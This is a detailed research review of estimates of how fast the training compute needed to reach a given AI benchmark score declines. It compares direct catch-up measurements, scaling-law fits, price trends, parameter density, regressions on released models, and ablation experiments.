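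The results also depend on which models are included. Using only those with Epoch AI's most confident compute estimates gives a median of 13 and a weighted mean of 47. Using every model with an estimate gives a median of 70 and a weighted mean of 55, but also an implausible rate of 10¹⁶ at a score of 50.

### A pair of Qwen models

As a check, Scher calculated by hand the training compute of two models from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Adding 10% for later training stages gives about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh as much, and scored higher. An elevenfold reduction in seven and a half months is equivalent to about 46-fold in a year.

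The older model was a reasonable starting point for the comparison because it slightly outperformed Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had trained with far more compute. The saving therefore does not come from choosing an inefficient model as the baseline.

However, the newer model cost more to use. It reasons at length before answering, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. At the prices Scher considered most representative, the tests cost about $38 on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one, so the elevenfold drop in training compute came with a roughly elevenfold rise in the cost of running the tests.

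The saving may not all have come from shifting compute from training to running the model. Scher also compared the two base models, which had not yet been trained to reason at length, and found that they had very similar abilities even though the newer one needed only about an eleventh of the compute. But the same team built both models, so it could use what it had learned from the first when it trained the second. A company without that experience might save less.

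### Objections to the estimate

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, at first argued that two models explained most of the result. Many people believe that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. When such a model is the first to reach a score, the next developer to reach it will appear to have greatly reduced the compute required. The line at 45 begins this way. Grok 3 reached that score in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, but the field had not become vastly more efficient in that week.

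In reply, Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44. Even the line at 45 remained very steep without Grok 3, at about 3,300 times a year. Shah accepted that the original objection was wrong, but said this was still a large change from removing two models, and was probably caused by just one of them.

Shah's more lasting suggestion was to report two rates, one for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. An entrant planning its budget would want the second rate, but the leading closed developers rarely disclose enough to estimate their compute. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first, but it was left out because its compute is unknown. If it were known to have used less compute than Grok 3, Grok 3 would not have appeared on the line. The missing data could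 also hide efficient models that came later, so Shah expected it to make the measured rate too low more often than too high.

**Errors in compute estimates.** An early version of the analysis produced a rate of about 200 because Epoch AI's database had wrong figures for two small models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher corrected the entries that looked clearly wrong, but ordinary noise remains, and it can make the line steeper whether an estimate is too low or too high. A model whose estimate is too low is more likely to set a record and pull down the end of the line. If the estimate is too high, the model usually drops out of the analysis, but it raises the start of the line if it was the first to reach its score. Giving more weight to lines with many models reduces this bias but does not remove it.

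The data also leave out most of the compute used after pre-training. Scher thought this compute was less than a tenth of the total for most models in the sample, with exceptions such as Grok 4. If newer models rely more on reinforcement learning, the data understate how much compute they used.

Even with perfect data, the line would pass only through the models that needed the least compute at the time, so it reflects the most efficient developers in the sample. Other entrants will need more compute. The rate is useful for a regulator who wants to know how soon anyone could train a model of a given ability, but it is too optimistic for an investor assessing an average start-up.

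**Training aimed at benchmarks.** Shah argued that later developers are more likely to train for the tests themselves, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Either would let a model reach the same score with less compute without matching the older model's general ability. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. The index also contained many recent tests of tool use and long tasks, which almost nobody was training for in 2023, so it may understate what the older models could have done. Scher defended such an index as suitable for someone who cares about the tasks of the day, though how much compute it would take to reproduce everything an earlier model could do is a different question. Epoch AI thinks that tuning to benchmarks should lower the estimates only slightly, because models generalise to some extent.

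For some of the oldest models, the scores were estimates by Artificial Analysis, which did not clearly explain how it made them. Scher said the estimates looked plausible, and that starting the analysis in July 2024, when most scores came from actual tests, gave a median of about 17 and a weighted mean of about 70.

**Reasoning models.** The analysis uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting and leaves out the cost of the extra tokens. Scher considers reasoning a genuine improvement in methods, much like the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Shah replied that training compute used to be a good proxy for what a developer paid for an ability, but that it no longer is because of reasoning models. Scher argued that running costs are small in absolute terms, citing research in which language models produced working cyber exploits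 for about $24 each. Shah thought running costs matter for the work that businesses currently want done.

Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different uses of a model. If a government fears that a model could help with a single catastrophic attack, an extra $30 in running costs would not stop the attacker. But a company that answers millions of requests a day could spend everything it saved on training on higher running costs.

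Despite these disputes, Scher and Shah ended up fairly close. Shah agreed that 3 is too low for the quantity being measured. When each forecast how much the compute needed for one particular score would fall over the next year, Scher's central figure implied a factor of 20 and Shah's a factor of about 13.

### The older figure of three times a year

The 3 comes from Ho and colleagues, whose *Algorithmic progress in language models* is the usual historical baseline. They did not compare individual models at a fixed score. They fitted a scaling law with time added to it, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023:

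loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. The exponential terms shrink each year, which lowers the loss for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The researchers used the rates at which these terms shrink to calculate how much less compute a later model needs for the same loss.

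They tried about 90 versions of the statistical model and checked how well each predicted data not used to fit it. In the version they preferred, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives a halving time of 7.8 months. These halving times correspond to catch-up rates of 2.7 and 2.9 times per year.

This rate was measured very differently from Scher's. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict Wikipedia and newspaper text, and they deliberately left out improvements made after pre-training. Reasoning training, better instruction-following and tool use all raise scores on the Artificial Analysis index, but they may not help models predict Wikipedia articles. Ho and colleagues also fitted their curve to models in general, not only to those that reached a given score with the least compute.

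Scher's rate also differs because it is meant to include copying, since a later entrant can train on the outputs of existing models. This is called distillation, and it can greatly reduce the compute needed. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities while using 3% of the compute. Distillation helps a follower reach an ability that already exists, but it doesn't let the leader reach a new one with the compute it has. Catch-up can therefore be much faster than the progress in methods that moves the frontier, and an entrant trying to overtake the leader could not count on needing 20 times less compute each year.

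Progress may also have sped up. Scher suspects it is considerably faster now than in 2020. Ho and colleagues compared progress before and after several possible turning points within the period they studied. It was always faster afterwards, but usually only slightly, and they had too little data to detect a modest change.

Their result is also less reliable over long periods. If the compute needed halved about every eight months, better methods had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as 22,000 times more compute. The researchers noted that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Later experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. The same problem is likely to affect any yearly rate extrapolated over a decade, whether it is threefold or twentyfold.

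### Estimates published in 2026

Epoch AI's February essay, which gave a best guess of 10 times a year, reviewed the research. Most of the estimates it collected, including Scher's, mainly reflect pre-training, because developers publish so little about the compute they use afterwards, but the best guess is meant to cover all of training. The few figures for the later stages are rough. Early reasoning models brought a one-time gain of about 10 times on some benchmarks. Anthropic has put post-training progress at 3 times a year without explaining how it reached that figure. Multiplying this by the 3 times a year for pre-training would give 9, which is close to Epoch AI's guess, but the match is weak evidence for the guess because Anthropic's figure has no stated basis.

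Epoch AI is wary of the direct method. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used a fifth of the compute for similar performance, so the method gave a reduction of 5¹², or more than 200 million times, a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied the same method to the Epoch Capabilities Index and found a median reduction of about 10 times a year, with individual rates from 2 to 400. Epoch AI calculated a lower rate, 2 to 5 times a year, from a comparison over a much longer period. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, but did far better on the MMLU exam. Epoch AI converted that improvement into a compute reduction using the relationship between compute and scores in OpenAI's other models.

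Other recent figures are lower still. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, but that range comes from a 2024 study, so it is not new evidence about recent models.

The estimates differ partly because they allow different things to change. With fixed data and model size, the rate is below 2. When developers can also improve their data and change model size, it is about 3. It reaches 10 or more when the measure also includes post-training and training on other models' outputs. An entrant that can do all of these things should use a figure near the upper end, and one that cannot get good data or a strong model's outputs should use a lower one.

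The question was still open in October. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The paper examines whether AI research could accelerate itself without more compute, and the rate of efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty in its answer.

### What prices can show

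Developers rarely publish their training compute, but anyone can look up what they charge. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark. This gave the full cost of running the test. They then estimated

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds(score) + β₂ × time

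where β₂ is the yearly change in the price of a given score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems, the price of a given score fell 5 to 10 times a year. With all models included, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two.

Some of this decline comes from cheaper chips and from competition that forces companies to accept thinner margins, rather than from better methods. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can offer these, so their price should stay close to the cost of running them. After the researchers also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining decline was about a factor of 3 per year.

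Their rates varied widely with the score, as the direct estimates do. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group and 1.7 a year for the lowest. The researchers suggest that makers of strong models may rely more on distillation, or on designs that use only part of the model for each token. In the middle group, the price of closed models dropped suddenly but the price of open models did not, which suggests that the drop came from competition rather than better technology.

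Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so it may not fall threefold when running costs do. Suppose a new model has a third of an old model's parameters and matches its score. Training compute would fall ninefold if the developer also cut the training text to a third, but it would not fall at all if the developer used three times as much text. Developers who expect many users have good reason to train a smaller model on more text, because they pay for training once but pay to run the model every day.

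Longer answers have the opposite effect, as the Qwen pair shows. They also explain why studies of the price per token find much faster declines. Scher calculated that the price per token for a given index score fell by a factor of about 37 a year by the median and 82 by the weighted mean, but newer models often use many more tokens for each question. Scher treated the slower decline in the full cost of running benchmarks as weak evidence for a catch-up rate below the 20 to 60 range.

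The 3 from prices does not confirm the 3 from pre-training. The pre-training figure describes the compute needed to train a model on text up to 2023, while the price figure describes the cost of using models in 2024 and 2025, so either could change without the other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both, along with a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives the halving times they imply as eight, seven and a half and six months.

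Prices are better evidence about who can use an existing ability than about who can build it. They also show that the leading models are becoming more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. When they held the cost of the test constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast. Rising running costs may also make training more expensive, because a model generates many answers during reinforcement learning. An entrant aiming for the current frontier might therefore face rising costs at that stage even as last year's scores become cheaper to reach.

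### Capability per parameter

Another line of research measures how much ability developers fit into a model of a given size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. The researchers trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve relating model size and amount of training text to loss. They used larger open models to relate loss to benchmark scores. From a model's score, they could then calculate how large a reference model trained on one trillion tokens would have to be to match it. Density is the effective parameter count divided by the actual count, so a 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter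 reference model has a density of 2.

Among 29 open base models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version of the study, covering February 2023 to April 2025, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. These figures mean the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of 11 to 12 each year, which looks very close to Epoch AI's best guess for training compute.

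In the Qwen pair, active parameters fell 22-fold but training compute fell only 11-fold, because the newer model was trained on about twice as much text. A density trend therefore overstates the fall in training compute whenever small models are trained on more text.

Xiao and colleagues also compared some models with versions that developers had compressed by pruning (removing parts of the network) or distillation. The smaller versions usually had lower density than the originals. Copying a strong model can save a lot of compute but still produce a model less capable than the best alternative of the same size.

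The densing law also depends heavily on which abilities the tests measure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. A model can't work out such a fact by reasoning, so it has to store it, and earlier research suggests a parameter can hold only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge. If the densing law applied to these questions, models of a fixed size should have improved by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, the gain was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

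A later entrant can therefore match a leader's reasoning scores with a much smaller model, but probably not its breadth of knowledge. It is less clear how much extra training compute an entrant would need to match that breadth. Li found that in models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicts factual knowledge better than the number active. An entrant could therefore store more facts by adding parameters that are active for only a few tokens. Its training compute would rise by less than the model's size suggests, but it would still need enough memory to hold all the parameters.

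## Separating compute from better methods

How much compute an entrant needs to match the leaders depends on how they got ahead. If their lead came mainly from better methods, an entrant that learns them can follow with modest compute. If it came mainly from larger training runs, the entrant will need large runs too, at least until methods improve further.

A trend in the best models can't show which explanation is right, because compute and methods improved together. If the best model gains ten points of ability in a year when frontier compute grows fivefold, the extra compute might account for nine of those points or for two. To find out, a researcher needs models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Comparing large and small models from the same month may overstate the effect of compute, because the labs with the most compute often also have better data and more experienced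 researchers.

This problem could distort the older estimate of threefold a year, because Ho and colleagues assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

### A regression on 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to separate the effects by accounting for who released each model and when. They gathered 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and adjusted each model's MMLU-Pro score for lucky guesses. Then they estimated

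log-odds(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures what all developers gained over time, and the developer term measures how much better a company does than small developers with the same compute. Any remaining difference is specific to the individual model.

The coefficient of 0.79 means ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by 2.2. That would raise a model from 50% to 69%, but a model at 90% would reach only 95%.

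Dividing any other term by 0.79 converts it to powers of ten of compute. The period term for the last nine months of data is 0.69, so a developer in the first year of the data would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical score from those nine months. The middles of the two periods are roughly twenty months apart, so the gain is about 3.5 times a year. This is far below Scher's 20, partly because the regression describes the average model and Scher's method follows only the most efficient ones. The term for the middle period is already 0.70, so the regression shows no further shared progress after that.

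Individual models varied much more than this. After adjusting for date and compute, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th percentile from the same major developer. On MATH Level 5 competition problems, the difference was 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as possible causes. One unusually efficient release is therefore weak evidence about how much compute the same company will need for its next model.

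Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. The developer explained 14%, shared progress about 7%, and 47% remained unexplained.

### Savings at low scores and at the frontier

The balance changes when only the best models are compared. The table compares the best model of the first period with the best of the last, and the first major-developer model to pass 15% with the smallest one that did so later. The lower rows show how much each factor contributed to the change in log-odds.

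| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Estimated compute (FLOP) | 7.9 × 10²³ to 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold and accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. The individual model's contribution is negative because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size and date. Mertens and colleagues also broke down the scores, not just the improvement, and attributed 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. They summarise this as 80 to 90% of frontier performance.

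At the 15% threshold, the compute needed fell 50-fold, and shared progress and the developer's own methods contributed about equally. When the researchers included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. A model had already passed this threshold in January 2023, little more than two years before the data end, so the compute needed fell at least 6-fold a year in the first case and 60-fold in the second. But Nvidia made the final model in the table, Minitron 4B, by pruning and distilling a larger model, and the compute figure leaves out the larger model's training.

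A 50-fold saving at 15% doesn't establish a similar saving at 85%. Several generations of developers had worked on small models that could pass the lower score, whereas GPT-4.5 came out in the last quarter of the data. Hardly anyone had had time to reproduce its score with less compute, so the data cannot show how quickly the compute needed would fall. The frontier result is similarly limited because it describes how leaders reached their scores, and a later entrant might find a way to reach them with less compute.

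The compute figures for 16 models are uncertain because the researchers relied on parameter and token counts estimated by the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the estimate for GPT-4.5, one of the 16, is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1 with the same coefficient, but compute still accounts for most of the improvement.

The researchers also repeated the analysis without those 16 models and concluded that compute still dominated, but this result depends on a compute figure that appears too high. The best remaining model is DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%, and the increase in log-odds from Llama 2 is about 1.8. The researchers attribute 1.5 of that to compute, though their breakdown contains an error, because the printed contributions add up to 1.2 and the printed total is 2.5. Their compute figure for DeepSeek V3, 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, appears to count all 671 billion of its parameters,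 although only 37 billion are active for each token. Counting only active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same coefficient, compute would then have contributed only about 0.5. The claim that compute explains nearly everything at the frontier therefore depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for GPT-4.5.

**The estimated compute coefficient differs between smaller and larger models.** Among the ten major developers, it is 1.10 for the smaller half of their models and 0.47 for the larger half. With the same methods, a model at 80% would need 2.1 times its compute to reach 85% by the first figure and 5.6 times by the second. The estimate of shared progress differs even more, from a 1.7-fold gain among the smaller models, which is statistically indistinguishable from none, to a 51-fold gain among the larger ones. Each half contains only 61 models, and errors in the compute estimates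 would tend to lower the coefficient. These figures are too imprecise to establish that methods helped large models more, but they make it unsafe to apply the 7.5-fold average to the frontier.

The main results come from a single multiple-choice exam. On MATH Level 5, the shared gain was 11-fold, and compute's share of frontier performance fell from 75% to 73%. Many of the 809 entries are variants of the same models. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 entries come from 211 base models.

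The data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the compute they use while answering is unknown. When these models were included, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become standard at the frontier, so the 80 to 90% figure mainly applies to an earlier way of building models.

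### How one slope changes the estimate

Any method that converts ability into compute depends on how much ability extra compute buys. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues made this explicit with a two-part model:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ability is measured on the original scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65.

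To estimate k, the researchers needed models of different sizes that shared the same algorithms and data. They found enough such models in only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They calculated b for the frontier models and found that it rose by about 0.3 a year, so the compute needed fell to about a sixth each year.

A lower k raises the estimated yearly reduction in compute because methods then account for more of the gain in ability, and each unit of ability is worth more compute. The frontier gained 0.55 units of ability a year. Suppose its compute grew fivefold a year. If k is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.32 units of the gain and methods for 0.23, so the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of e^(0.23/0.20), or about 3, each year. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for 0.19 units and methods for 0.36,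 and the factor is e^(0.36/0.12), or about 20. The table gives the paper's own estimates for models at the frontier of ability.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly reduction in compute | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
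| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |

The researchers are suspicious of the low k from Llama 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their estimate from all models ignores release dates when estimating k, so it attributes to compute the gains from methods that improved over the same period. In another test, they estimated the effects of compute and release date together and found a 20-fold yearly reduction, which implies a k of about 0.12. The estimate can therefore change severalfold depending on whether it accounts for release date, as one would expect when compute grows as methods improve.

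The same uncertainty applies when converting an ability gap to a compute ratio. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. If they all used equally good methods, the weakest would have needed about 2.7 times as much compute to match the best if k was 0.20, and 5.3 times as much if k was 0.12.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis because the compute for a distilled model's final training run doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher model. But labs often don't disclose distillation, and even frontier models may rely on it. Ho and colleagues mention that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Labs also train many recent models on text that other models generated, and it isn't obvious how much of this text would justify excluding a model.

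An estimate of how far new methods can push the frontier should exclude distilled models, but a budget for a new entrant should include them if the entrant will be able to copy a stronger model. The choice made little difference in this dataset. Including distilled models added the Qwen 2.5 family to the estimate of k and lowered the central rate from sixfold to about fivefold a year.

As a check that doesn't require k, the researchers also applied the direct method to overlapping ranges of ability 0.3 units wide. The median reduction was about 10-fold a year, but the rates depended heavily on the level of ability. Two overlapping ranges at or below GPT-4's level gave rates of 300-fold and 400-fold, while the two highest ranges, roughly between GPT-4.5 and o1, each gave 2-fold.

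This fits the idea that savings are smaller near the frontier, but each range included at most a dozen models, and developers had less time to reduce the compute needed for the strongest ones. The researchers themselves consider the direct method quite unreliable.

### Changing one method at a time

Experiments avoid much of this difficulty because the researcher chooses the methods and the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes two sets of experiments. In the first, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues swapped components of a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters for older or newer ones, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

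Most changes made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output, made training 1.17 times as efficient, and a newer way of encoding word order made it 1.44 times as efficient. Schedules for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, differed by less than 5%. Two changes had larger effects. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, made training 1.87 times as efficient, and replacing an older optimiser with AdamW made it 1.67 times as efficient.

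These gains don't multiply when combined. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer with four older components and compared it with the modern one. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold difference in efficiency, but the researchers measured a 1.33-fold difference. A component may matter a lot in a system designed around it and much less elsewhere. A later developer that estimates its compute needs by combining the savings in published papers could therefore badly underestimate them.

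Better data may explain part of what these small changes leave out. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data and model design together. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both made it about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57 times per year, well short of the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied.

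Anyone can download these recipes and texts, so the savings are available to newcomers and leaders alike. The experiment leaves out synthetic data, post-training and improvements that only help in larger runs, so the real rate could be higher.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues' second set of experiments tested whether a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They trained modern Transformers, retro Transformers and LSTMs, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs covered a similar range. For each design, the researchers measured how the avoidable part of the loss fell as compute rose:

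avoidable loss = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the newer components save about the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. To match a modern Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), so the saving grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute.

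At around 10¹⁵ FLOP, the modern Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM. The researchers estimated total progress since LSTMs to be about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. They extrapolated that it would be 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023.

The other gain that grew with compute came from a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and text. An influential 2020 OpenAI study (Kaplan and colleagues) recommended spending most additional compute on parameters. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase parameters and text about equally. The formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix implies that the newer rule saves about a fifth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but makes training 7 times as efficient at 10²³ and 46 times as efficient at 10²⁵. This change and the switch to Transformers together made up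 88% of the total gain to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Gains of this kind favour developers with more compute. A decade of better methods gave a small developer training at 10¹⁶ FLOP a gain of about 20-fold, while a frontier developer gained thousands-fold. The small developer's gain is less than the 32-fold that Gundlach and colleagues expect from a decade of Moore's law. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers also widens the performance gap between two developers who both switch, because ten times the compute cuts the avoidable loss by 14% with LSTMs and by 19% with Transformers. The weaker developer still needs ten times its compute to catch up, but its performance is further behind until then.

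Developers with more compute are also better placed to discover such methods. A method that saves a lot of compute in a large run may show little benefit in a small one. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale but failed at large scale. Later entrants need less compute to find good methods if the leaders publish what worked instead of keeping it secret.

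Every serious entrant now starts with a Transformer and a sensible balance of parameters and text, so adopting these methods no longer saves it compute relative to its rivals. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of growing mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as they get larger. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers doesn't grow at all, assuming the newer design always saves half the compute. The historical rate of efficiency gains can therefore be high even if developers who already use current methods make no new savings.

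The 3,360-fold estimate is uncertain because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the estimate extends the measured curve by about five orders of magnitude. If the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a 25% error in either direction in the measured difference between the two exponents would change the estimate to as little as 485-fold or as much as almost 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the difference between the exponents.

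Studies of released models haven't found the same pattern. Ho and colleagues allowed the exponents to change over time in one version of their 2024 model and judged the effect negligible. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the compute coefficient rose between periods and found it about 25% higher in the last period than in the first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither result is strong evidence against the experiments. It is hard to tell a steeper curve from a shifted one in historical data, and the Mertens data begin long after Transformers had replaced LSTMs.

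Some later evidence suggests that the experiments understate the advantage of scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models increased with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant twofold gain. The benefit of reinforcement learning may also increase with compute, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before it can learn from its successes, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

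Improvements in data may follow the opposite pattern. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. Forethought also cites a study in which the benefit of filtering fell as compute rose, until it was better not to filter at all. This could help explain why the compute needed for low scores has fallen so quickly. It also means that a company's large savings on a small model could shrink when it builds a frontier one.

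*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that methods have favoured large runs partly because developers expected to have more compute each year. It suggests that developers facing a lasting shortage of compute might find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. An entrant with little compute could then do better than the historical pattern implies, though it would have to develop some of those methods itself.

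## How saturation, noise and contamination narrow measured gaps

Most claims that later developers have caught up rest on benchmark scores, so it matters how closely a score gap tracks a compute gap. In the regression in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds of a correct answer. For two models built with equally good methods, this gives

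compute ratio = 10^((higher log-odds − lower log-odds) / 0.79)

The table applies the formula to three pairs of models, with a three-point gap within each pair. The last two columns use the slopes that the same study estimated separately for the smaller and larger models of major developers.

| Scores | Ratio at slope 0.79 | Ratio at slope 1.10 (smaller models) | Ratio at slope 0.47 (larger models) |
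|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 53% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 90% and 93% | 3 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 95% and 98% | 16 | 7 | 100 |

The ratios differ because a three-point gain removes a larger share of a model's errors when its score is already high. Going from 50% to 53% removes 6% of the errors, while going from 95% to 98% removes 60%.

These figures are only illustrative. The slope comes from one benchmark, on which the best model in the data scored about 85%, so the bottom row extends the line well beyond the evidence. Real models also differ in their methods, often by more than the ratios in the table.

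### Ceilings

A test's ceiling can hide a large difference between models. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older test of materials science, but were 18.7 points apart on the harder problems in *FrontierMat* (2026). At a slope of 0.79, the MaScQA gap would imply a compute ratio of about 1.06, and the FrontierMat gap would imply a ratio of at least 9, whatever the two scores were. Nobody has measured the slope on either test, so neither ratio is an estimate of the models' compute.

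How soon small models reach the ceiling depends on the subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score that the best models of a given size can attain. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period studied, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which tests more knowledge. By the end of that period, making a model larger raised the log-odds of its score more on MATH than on MMLU-Pro. But a larger model could score at most six points above the best 13-billion-parameter models on MATH, so its advantage there barely showed in the scores.

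Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is across 60 text benchmarks. For each one they compared the best model with the fifth best:

saturation index = e^(−(score gap / standard error of the gap)²)

The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. It was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks and 0.9 or higher on 14. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the difference was not statistically significant. In a joint analysis of many properties, a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Benchmarks with more questions separated the leading models better.

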